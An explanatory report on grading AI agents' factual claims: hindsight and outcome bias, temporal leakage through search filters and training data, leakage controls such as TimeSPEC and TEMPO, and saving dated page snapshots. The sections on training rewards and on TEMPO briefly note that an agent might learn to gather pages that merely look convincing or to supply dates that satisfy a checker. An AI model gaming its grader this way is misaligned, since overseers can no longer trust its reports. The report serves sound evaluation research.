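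Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the account without an ending. Four other groups each read it with a different final sentence, which presented one of four possible endings as the true one. For three of these groups, that ending was false. All the students then divided 100% among the four endings according to how likely the account made each one.

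The students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, which covered several events, students gave an ending a higher probability if they thought it had happened, by 10.8 points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had.

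An assessor told to ignore the outcome may still be influenced by it. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and the reported ending still gained 9.2 points. In the third, students who knew an ending predicted the answers of others who didn't, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither gain differed significantly from the original 10.8 points.

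FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks replications of these experiments, lists two failures and one success. The successful replication repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on the second error. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The mean rating of the decision was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether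 the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

Someone rating a physician might suspect that the physician knew more than the description included. The third experiment removed this doubt by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, the 40 students rated the choice to take a gamble 9.9 points higher when it won than when it lost. They rated the choice to turn a gamble down 5.0 points higher when it would have lost than when it would have won.

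In the fifth experiment, the bias favoured the worse decision. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, than after a red one. But when the classmate switched after a red card and drew red again, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. When both cards were black, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

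Later, much larger studies had similar results to the first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found outcome bias. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the mean rating of the bypass decision was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The survey's versions of the case also gave different risks of death, 8% or 2%, so this comparison isolates the effect of the outcome less well than the original did.

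Baron and Hershey think outcomes are sometimes relevant. They distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows and what both know. If the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that there were warning signs. A grader that sees only the agent's recommendation of Harbour Hall is in this position. But if it also has a complete record of the pages the agent saw and those it could have found, the closure is no further evidence of the quality of the agent's work.

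American law has a similar rule for police officers' use of force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge it from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. The officer's good or bad intentions don't determine whether the force was reasonable, just as an agent's assurance that it searched carefully doesn't make its search reasonable.

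Workplace case reviews can follow the same principle. A bulletin from the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises reviewers to consider what was known when a decision was made, and suggests asking people how they would decide in other scenarios, in case they are relying on a rule that has merely worked before. Such questions would be a good way to expose the agent that guessed Station Rooms.

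### Whether model graders have the same bias

No one seems to have published a figure for how much knowing the outcome changes a model grader's verdict on an agent's work, but several related tests exist.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests seven language-model judges for a set of known biases. One bias, fallacy oversight, is to ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. The paper's example is an answer that argues 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge with this bias would presumably also pass the lucky recommendation of Station Rooms.

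*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a design closer to Fischhoff's third experiment. A model estimates a value as independent evaluators who don't know the true value would. In a second version, it also receives the true value. If its estimate moves towards the true value, it has shown hindsight bias. This design tests estimates, though, and a grader might behave differently when it scores somebody's work.

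*HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether models asked to make decisions as of a past date, such as proposing trades in September 2008, use what they learned in training about later events. A grader whose training data includes the closure of Harbour Hall could likewise use that knowledge to judge a claim made before the closure, even if nobody tells it the outcome.

A developer can test a grader directly by adapting Baron and Hershey's design. Take 50 records of agents recommending venues, all ending at task time, and make three copies of each. The first copy has no outcome, the second adds that the venue was open, and the third adds that it had closed. The grader scores every copy for support at task time, in separate sessions. The measure of bias is:

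Outcome effect = (mean score with "open") − (mean score with "closed")

The difference in scores between copies that report a good outcome and copies that report a bad one should be close to zero, since the evidence is identical. Comparing both with the copies without an outcome shows whether a good outcome raises the scores or a bad one lowers them.

As an easier check, a developer could search the grader's written explanations for phrases that signal hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on biased language in news, lists examples such as "anyone could have seen this coming" and "they should have known". Such a phrase doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong, because sometimes the agent should have known, as when it missed a notice on the hall's home page.

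### The argument over current facts

Huang and colleagues defend judging a claim by whether it is valid when graded, because outdated advice serves the user badly. If an agent sends someone with forty guests to a hall that turns out to be closed, it doesn't help that person that the agent had good evidence.

One objection to grading answers against the facts on the grading date is that it penalizes the agent for events it couldn't have known about. If a hall was open on 3 March but shut down on 25 March, an agent graded on 10 April fails for recommending it, even though the recommendation worked on the night of the dinner. An agent that guessed passes if its hall happens to still be open. In EverydayBench, the score for the same answers fell by 7.56 points within a month.

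The example also shows a gap in the argument from usefulness. The user needs the information to hold when they act on it. If a claim is true from *a* until *b* and the user acts at time *u*, the recommendation is useful if *a* ≤ *u* < *b*. This condition doesn't depend on when the work is graded. For a purchase on the same evening, *u* is close to task time, while for the dinner it is 20 March. Grading the work immediately, as Huang and colleagues do for their main comparisons, makes little difference for the purchase but can't show whether the hall will still be open for the dinner.

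An agent can reasonably be held responsible for later changes that it could have foreseen. If a shop's page gives 5 March as the end of a sale, an agent that quotes the sale price on the 3rd to someone who plans to buy on the 10th has ignored available evidence. Judging the claim by its support at task time already covers this case, provided that the grader reads the recommendation as a claim about the 10th.

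A better argument for looking at later outcomes is that they can be informative in large numbers. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can correct beliefs about probabilities over a series of similar decisions. Suppose two agents each recommend 500 venues for similar requests in the same week, and 2% of one agent's venues prove to be closed compared with 9% of the other's. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, and the second agent probably checks less carefully or relies on poorer sources. Outcomes are therefore fair evidence for comparing agents, even though a single closed venue proves very little about either.

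### Which standard suits which purpose

| Purpose | Standard | Evidence the grader should use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing why one piece of work went wrong | Support at task time | Pages the agent saw and findable pages, dated no later than the claim |
| Testing an agent together with its tools | Support at task time | All public pages, dated no later than the claim |
| Comparing how often systems are right | Truth at task time | The best evidence of any date |
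| Deciding whether to rely on an old report today | Validity at grading time | Current pages |

Evidence from after a claim was made can show whether the claim was true, but not whether it was supported at the time. A notice dated 5 March that the hall closed on 28 February proves that the recommendation was false on 3 March. It doesn't show that the agent was careless, because the notice didn't exist yet.

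Rewards for training are a harder case. If a developer rewards only true claims, a lucky guess gets as much reward as careful work, and the agent loses reward over closures it couldn't have discovered. Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that this could teach an agent to avoid whole categories of question, as models did when their correct answers were repeatedly rejected. Support is easier to fake than truth, so an agent rewarded only for support might learn to collect pages that look convincing to the grader. A developer could give the full reward for a true claim with good support, a partial one for a false claim with good support, and nothing for a guess. The right size for the partial reward would have to be found by experiment.

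### Reporting two verdicts

A single grade can't show both whether a claim was true and whether the agent had good grounds for it. Reporting the two separately gives four possible results, here with the agents from the example:

| | Agent had good support | Agent lacked good support |
|---|---|---|
| True at task time | Checks the website of Station Rooms and recommends it | Guesses Station Rooms |
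| False at task time | Recommends Harbour Hall before the notice of 5 March | Recommends Harbour Hall despite a notice on its home page |

When a well-supported claim turns out to be false, the agent may need better sources, or the error may have been unavoidable. An agent that makes a true claim without support should check more, but this problem is easy to miss because the claim is correct.

Publishing all four counts is necessary because the two totals alone don't show how many true claims lack good support. If 90 of an agent's 100 claims are true and 86 have good support, anywhere from 4 to 14 of the true claims could lack it.

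Each verdict also needs its own date and its own "unable to establish", because the truth may be known when the old pages are lost, or the other way round. The grader should settle support first, before it sees anything from after task time. For the first agent, with the notice of 5 March, the entry could read:

- *Support at task time:* yes. The booking page listed 20 March as free, and the home page had no closure notice. Evidence dated 3 March; standard used: findable pages and pages the agent saw.
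- *Truth at task time:* false. The hall had closed on 28 February. Evidence dated 5 March.

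## Keeping later information out of the grading

A grader deciding whether an agent had good grounds on 3 March for recommending Harbour Hall has to disregard the closure notice of 5 March. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after a chosen date enters a process that should use only earlier information. The grader may retrieve a page that contains the later information, or it may have learned the information in training. Either way, information about the outcome can bias its verdict, as the previous section described.

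Most measurements of leakage come from research on forecasting. Researchers who test a model's predictions rarely want to wait for the events, so they ask about past events and tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. This is called backtesting. If later information leaks in, the model looks like a better forecaster than it is. A grader that judges by past evidence faces the same restriction, but it is grading rather than forecasting, so the effect sizes below may not apply to it.

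### An audit of search-engine date filters

The obvious way to keep later pages out is to use a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches for each question, and the filter limited the results to pages from before the day the question opened. The searches returned 38,879 pages from Google, about 99 per question, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which had usable results for 389 of the questions.

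The model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4 for later information. The examples in the table are adapted from the model's instructions. They concern a question, opened in January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024.

| Score | Later information on the page | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or none that is relevant | A "Copyright 2024" line |
| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | The treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 |
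| 2 | A weak hint | X joined a related initiative in 2023 |
| 3 | A strong hint, or the answer to part of the question | X's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 |
| 4 | The answer itself | The official register shows that X ratified and that Y is not eligible |

About a third of the pages contained some later information (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). The next table gives the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

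| Score of at least one page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 (the answer itself) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labelled 134 pages to check the model's scores. The model gave the same score as the labellers on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as equal. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.85, so most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For score 4, the model's F1 was 0.82. F1 combines the share of score-4 pages the model found with how often it was right when it gave a 4. The researchers also used these labels while refining the model's instructions, so agreement on new pages may be lower.

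The percentages by question are more sensitive to errors than the percentages by page, because one wrongly scored page out of 99 is enough to count a question as leaking. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, and these errors were independent, about 39% of questions would have at least one such page. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The model may also have missed leaks, because it read only selected passages of long pages.

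Leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, 46.3% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025, presumably because the newer pages had had less time to change. A grader checking last month's work should therefore find fewer leaks than one checking work from three years ago.

### What the leaks did to forecasts

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If *p* is the probability given to an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

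Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of the Google pages and had it forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after its training data ended.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
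|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Giving the model more than 70 clean pages barely improved its forecasts compared with giving it none, while five strongly leaking pages cut its score by more than half (lower is better). The improvement from the leaking pages also shows that many of the leaks were real, since false alarms wouldn't have helped the model forecast.

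The figures probably overstate the effect on an ordinary backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page with the answer, which was true of only 41.0% of questions in the Google audit. The model also received the leaking pages on their own, whereas a real search would mix them with dozens of clean ones.

### How later information gets past a date filter

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information can get past a date filter. The simplest is an update to an old page. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a launch database that dated from 2017 but whose maintainers had added launches up to 2023. Harbour Hall's home page could leak information in the same way, because it may be ten years old and still carry the notice of 5 March.

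Material around an article can reveal later information even if the article itself hasn't changed. The same search returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

A page's own date can also be wrong. For a question from November 2021 about whether another state would join NATO, one result listed its last update as 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland joined in 2023. A program that double-checks each result by reading the date on the page would accept this one.

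The fourth mechanism is the absence of information. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025, and a reader can infer the answer because the timeline shows no war. A current list of the city's venues that leaves out Harbour Hall would have the same effect. Such a leak is hard to remove by deleting sentences, because no sentence states the later fact.

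The order of search results can also leak later information, even if every page is old and unchanged. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a search engine applies today's ranking system to old pages. They searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explained the Electoral College, which had no special connection with that date until the events in Washington on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only with COVID-19. These are single examples, and nobody has measured how much the ranking bias affects results.

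Search ranking matters most when the grader has to decide what a reasonable search would have found. If many people later looked up the closure of Harbour Hall, page 14 of the licensing report might now rank near the top of the results. The grader would then mark the agent down for missing a page that was very hard to find on 3 March.

Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only sources with reliable dates, such as Wikipedia and some news sites, and ranking them by plain word matching or with an older model. Both measures would make the search less useful. Paleka and colleagues are more doubtful about discarding every page that contains later information, because an earlier version of the page may have contained important evidence. If a filter removed the hall's home page because of the notice of 5 March, the grader would lose a page that supported the agent's recommendation.

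In their example from finance, the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures. A grader that checked a report from 2000 against one of these databases would mark correctly quoted earnings as wrong. It would need a copy of the data saved before the revision. The next section covers such copies.

### Evidence dates in fact-checking

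Automated fact-checking is closer to grading than forecasting is, since the system receives a claim and evidence and returns a verdict. Many of its datasets had the same problem with dates. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) requires that evidence be sufficient to refute the claim and that it not come from an existing fact-checking article. None of the datasets it surveyed met both requirements. A fact-checking article appears after the claim and states the verdict, so a model can copy the answer without checking the claim. The paper's experiments showed that models trained on one large dataset relied on such evidence.

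To keep out later information, *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, let its annotators use only documents published before the claim. It also orders the claims by date, so the test claims are the latest and a model whose training ended before them can't have seen how they turned out. This second protection weakens as newer models have later training cutoffs. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) applies the same rule to evidence, but only 22 of its test claims are newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cutoff of January 2025.

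Lu and Setiawan checked how well the rule on evidence had worked in *AVeriTeC*. The dataset contains 5,565 pieces of evidence for claims labelled as supported or refuted. They found a usable publication date for 2,232 of these, and 419 of those (18.8%) were newer than the claim. The tools may be part of the reason, since El Lahib and colleagues include the dataset among projects that relied on search filters or reported publication dates. But Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample of their dates by hand, so some of the 419 may be errors.

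They then measured how much the later evidence helped by having the model Qwen3-14B judge 2,513 claims twice, once with evidence dated no later than the claim and once with evidence of any date.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some dated earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
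| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

For the first group, the restricted version contained no evidence, so the 9.0 points combine the effect of later information with the effect of having any evidence to read. The 3.1 points for the second group are a better estimate of leakage, but still an upper limit, because the restricted version also lacked older evidence that nobody could date. The second group makes up fewer than half of the claims, so it contributes only about 1.4 points to the overall gain of 6.3, not the 3.1 that Lu and Setiawan present as part of it.

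On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, the gain was 0.05 points, because 91% of the evidence in the unrestricted version also passed the date rule. The amount of leakage therefore depends heavily on how the pages were collected, and it also depends on the search tool. *ClaimCheck* (2025) limits its own web search to documents published before the claim, but its developers couldn't do the same for the GPT-4o models they compared it with, which used OpenAI's web search tool.

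### What a grader learned in training

A grader can recall later events only if its training continued past the task time. That is unlikely for work finished yesterday, but often true when a new model grades work that is a year or more old.

Lu and Setiawan looked for such memories by having Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 claims without any evidence, first as written and then with people, places and dates replaced by labels. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. For instance, it accepted with certainty that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but rejected the same sentence without the names. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model also rejected more of the false claims.

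Hiding names makes any claim harder to check, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, a model trained on text from before 2018. Its acceptance of true claims rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. This suggests that Qwen's drop came mostly from losing access to memorized facts, although GPT-2-XL is so weak that the comparison is rough. The test also doesn't show whether Qwen learned a fact from reports published before the claim, which a fact-checker could have used, or from later ones.

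### Comparing results before and after the training cutoff

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events from before its training cutoff with its scores on later events. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 points of Brier score relative to human forecasters. This is probably because a model knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie call this recency and treat it as legitimate knowledge.

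They define the bias they want to measure as:

*B* = average of (*m*₀ − *m*) over questions settled before the cutoff

Here *m* is the model's actual loss, such as its Brier score, and *m*₀ is the loss it would have had without leaked information. Nobody can observe *m*₀, so if a model's average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.10, *m*₀ could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and *B* anything from 0 to 0.90. Zhang and Stadie prove that adding questions doesn't narrow this range.

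An estimate therefore needs an assumption from outside the scores, and they offer two. One is that without leakage, performance would change gradually around the cutoff. A sudden rise in the loss at that date then measures the leakage just before it. The other uses a second model that can't have seen the answers, and assumes that recency affects both models equally:

*B* = (tested model's loss after − before) − (second model's loss after − before)

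Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.12 before the cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the second model's rises from 0.17 to 0.21. The estimate is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04, so the corrected loss before the cutoff is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate will be too high.

A vague memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score almost as much as a clear one. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome, it reduces the Brier score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose that, without the leak, the forecast for an event that happened would be 40%, which scores 0.36. Moving it halfway to certainty gives 70% and a score of 0.09, a reduction of three quarters.

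Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that one copy's text included articles giving the outcomes of forecasting questions. That copy's advantage was close to zero on questions without such articles and 0.063 on questions with 64 each. The sudden change at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, about twice the average advantage of 0.024. The method detected the leak but overestimated it, partly because the planted outcomes were mostly "no" and made the copy worse at later questions.

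On real models the results were mostly negative. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) when Zhang and Stadie compared it with forecasts that two related models had made before the events, but only 60 of the questions in that comparison came from before GPT-5.5's cutoff. The negative results don't rule out leakage of less than about 0.05 to 0.11, which is as large as the effects Zhang and Stadie were looking for.

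The same design could test graders, since the mathematics applies to any loss with an upper limit. A developer would need verdicts from people who had seen only the evidence available at the time of the task, and could then count the grader's errors on cases settled before and after its cutoff. None of these studies tests graders this way.

### Telling the model to ignore later facts

The easiest control is to tell the model to ignore later information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They compared 201 questions settled before all the models' knowledge cutoffs with 276 settled after them. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Well-publicised events are probably harder for a model to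 ignore.

Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so the questions were about equally difficult. Recency could still explain part of the remaining gap, but that would also be a problem for a grader. A grader that has to judge by what was known on 1 January 2023 must not use anything it learned from the following months, whether or not that includes the outcome.

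An explanation that mentions no later facts is only weak evidence that the grader didn't use them. With the instruction in place, 98.8% of explanations from models trained to reason contained no reference to later facts, slightly more than the 98.2% from other models. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap, 0.086 compared with 0.064 when they answered directly.

Better instructions may help. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that such instructions showed promise but had clear limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that two recall-based prompts consistently did better than asking for a direct or step-by-step answer. The gains were largest on questions only causally related to the later facts.

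### Tracing each claim to a dated source

TimeSPEC, a system presented in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, checks the model's reasons instead of trusting it to obey. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a prediction with reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and removes those that the public could not have verified by the chosen date.
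3. If it removed any, the model runs different searches and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. The model makes its final prediction from the task and the claims that passed.

The researchers measured leakage as the share of the reasoning that came from later information, giving more weight to claims that had more influence on the prediction. The table shows this share, followed by accuracy (one minus the Brier score), for 1,942 questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data.

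| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 80.5% | 2.7%, 86.8% | 1.0%, 83.9% |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6%, 79.9% | 1.7%, 86.8% | 0.8%, 84.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1%, 85.4% | 8.9%, 87.8% | 4.7%, 84.2% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 83.9% | 1.0%, 87.4% | 0.8%, 83.9% |

Date-filtered search increased leakage for every model. On another 827 questions that were settled after every model's knowledge cutoff, leakage with search was between 16.7% and 18.5%. The models couldn't have memorized those answers, which makes this separate evidence that date filters fail. TimeSPEC reduced leakage on these questions to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

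The researchers conclude that search and checking are both necessary. That holds for Qwen, but Claude Sonnet 4 did just as well with self-review and no search. A deeper problem is that the measure covers only the claims a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that forecasts can benefit from later knowledge even when the written reasoning shows none of it, and the model that makes TimeSPEC's final prediction still has all the knowledge from its training.

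In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had to rank groups of five shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. On a scale where a random order averages 0.5, it scored 0.704 with the instruction alone and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. The researchers regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time. But they have no rankings from such analysts to compare it with, and 12.2% of the weighted reasoning still came from later information.

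### Training a model to respect dates

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, train the model itself to keep to a date, as Ding and colleagues did with their critiques. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, each with a list of evidence and source dates. If any answer in the group uses later information, every answer receives a reward based only on its number *n* of later claims:

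reward = e^(−0.5*n*)

An answer with no claims that use later information scores 1, an answer with one such claim scores 0.61, and an answer with two scores 0.37. Accuracy counts only when no answer in the group contains such a claim. If accuracy and leakage scores were simply averaged, differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for leakage.

For Qwen3.5-35B, the table gives the share of later claims, followed by a performance score from 0 to 1. The last column covers questions settled after the model's cutoff, using only the instruction.

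| Task | Instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares | 12.7%, 0.690 | 1.5%, 0.590 | 2.4%, 0.630 | 0.2%, 0.497 |
| Athletes' salaries | 11.9%, 0.558 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.4%, 0.549 |
| Court decisions | 2.1%, 0.675 | 0.8%, 0.811 | 0.6%, 0.741 | 0.0%, 0.647 |

TEMPO greatly reduced leakage, but TimeSPEC reduced it further in five of six comparisons across this model and an older one. TEMPO's advantage is that it needs less computation, since the trained model answers in one pass without searching. The training also seems to transfer to related subjects, since it covered other sports and the salary test used basketball players.

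The evidence that the trained model ignores later facts is weaker. The leakage count relies on source dates that the model supplies and a checker adjusts if they look implausible. Training used the same kind of check to reward the model, so part of what it learned may be to give dates the checker accepts. Zhang and Stadie also take TEMPO's lead over the last column as a sign of skill, but this compares performance before and after the cutoff. Their study of backtesting showed that such comparisons can't separate skill from recency and leakage.

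### What a grader can take from this

The findings about pages carry over most directly to grading, because an updated page contains the later information no matter who reads it. The rates may differ for venues and shops, since the audit covered questions about world events. It is also unknown how much a leak would change a grade. Leaks usually make the score look better in forecasting, but in grading they could raise or lower it, depending on the outcome.

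The safest way to avoid leakage from training is probably to use a grader released before the task time. Paleka and colleagues prefer the release date to the stated training cutoff because the developer may have added data after that cutoff. An older grader will lack information about version 4.2 of the software library, but dated evidence can supply it. The older grader may also be a weaker model.

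If the grader has to be newer, a developer could divide the work as TimeSPEC does. One program collects the pages and removes passages from after the task time, and a separate grader with no search tool scores the submission using what remains. This should limit leaks from pages, but the grader could still use later information from its training. To check for that, the developer could replace "Harbour Hall" with "Venue A" throughout the submission and the evidence, then compare the verdicts. A different verdict would suggest that the grader had relied on information about the hall from its training.

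The choice of cases can also reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the question is used in a test in 2025, a forecaster can rule out "yes" from the test date alone, because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Similarly, if a developer sends only failed recommendations for review, a grader with that information can infer, without seeing any later page, that the hall was closed. Mixing in successful recommendations, without marking which are which, removes that clue.

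## Saving pages and environments for later grading

A grader can judge by earlier evidence only if somebody has saved it. Once the owner of Harbour Hall adds the closure notice to its home page, no date filter can bring back the page as it stood on 3 March. A snapshot is a fixed, dated copy of pages, files or a whole environment. Months later, a grader can use a snapshot from 3 March to check the agent's recommendation against the page as it was then.

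Most published snapshots freeze part of the web so that many agents can do the same tasks with the same pages, sometimes years apart. This also helps graders, because the pages an agent cites stay as the agent found them.

### Taking a snapshot step by step

In the first section's example, an agent opens a software library's project page on 3 March and finds version 4.2. To preserve that page for a later grader, the developer needs software that does six things:

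1. *Capture the page when the agent opens it.* The best copy is the response that the agent's own browser received. A second program that visits an hour later may get an edited page, a version for another country or a test for human visitors.
2. *Record where and when it came from.* The record needs the address the agent requested, the address it reached after any redirect, the time with its time zone, and a hash of the content.
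3. *Store the original file and the text that the agent read.* Tools usually convert a page to plain text first. If the conversion dropped a table, the agent never saw it, and the grader can find this out only by comparing the two versions. Bosse, Evans and colleagues keep both in *Deep Research Bench* (2025), a test of web research agents.
4. *Index the copy by address and time.* A request for the project page as of 3 March should return the newest copy made on or before that date.
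5. *Serve the copy to the grader.* The grader's tools should read from the store and have no connection to the live web. *FutureSim* (2026) has this arrangement for forecasting agents, which can open only news articles published up to a simulated date.
6. *Follow a fixed rule when a page is missing.* The developer should choose the rule before seeing any grades.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, so a later grader can repeat the calculation and confirm that the copy is unaltered. The hash doesn't prove that the page came from the website or that the recorded date is right, because someone could have hashed a forged page. If a customer and a supplier might later dispute a grade, they can deposit the hash with a third party on the day the page is saved.

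When the saved copy of a page is missing, the grader can look for a copy in a public archive, open the live page or return "unable to verify". The first two options may supply a version from the wrong day, so the log should show which option the grader used.

### How much to save

| Scope | What a grader can check later | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The excerpts the agent read | Whether each claim matches the text the agent saw | Whether the rest of the page contradicted it |
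| Every page the agent opened | Whether the agent misquoted or overlooked anything on those pages | Whether another page would have changed the answer |
| A fixed collection the agent must search | What else the agent could have found there, and how other agents do on the same task | Whether the open web had better evidence |
| A whole simulated environment | What the agent did, such as placing an order, and what other agents do from the same starting point | Whether the real website would have responded in the same way |

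In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult research questions, the standard search tool shows an agent only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer doesn't appear in that opening excerpt of any document that contains it. The safest record is the whole page with the excerpt marked, because a grader who can't tell which part the agent saw could blame it for missing text the tool never displayed, and saving only the excerpt would hide any correction further down the page.

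Saving every page the agent opens takes little storage. Documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* average about 32,000 characters, so the text of 30 such pages is roughly a megabyte, although the original files with their images are larger. Search result lists are worth saving too. If "Harbour Hall is closing" appeared as a title in the results and the agent never opened the page, the list is the only evidence that the agent saw the warning.

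Those records are enough to show whether an agent had good evidence for its claim. Checking what else a reasonable search would have found requires a collection that includes pages the agent never opened. The developer has to decide how much to save before the task begins, because a page that nobody saved that day may be impossible to recover.

### Building a collection for agents to search

Nobody can store the whole web, so anyone building a fixed collection has to guess which pages agents will request. Bosse and colleagues did this for RetroSearch, a system that serves stored pages through a search tool resembling Google's. *Deep Research Bench* had 89 tasks when they published it, and FutureSearch, the company behind it, now lists 169.

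For each task, a program searches for background information and uses the results to write more specific searches, which lead to further ones. For a task about cybersecurity incidents, it might look for major ransomware attacks, annual reports and estimates of financial damage. It then downloads the pages it finds, between 4,000 and 189,000 per task. Bosse and colleagues avoided using an agent to choose the searches, because the collection might then have favoured agents that search in a similar way.

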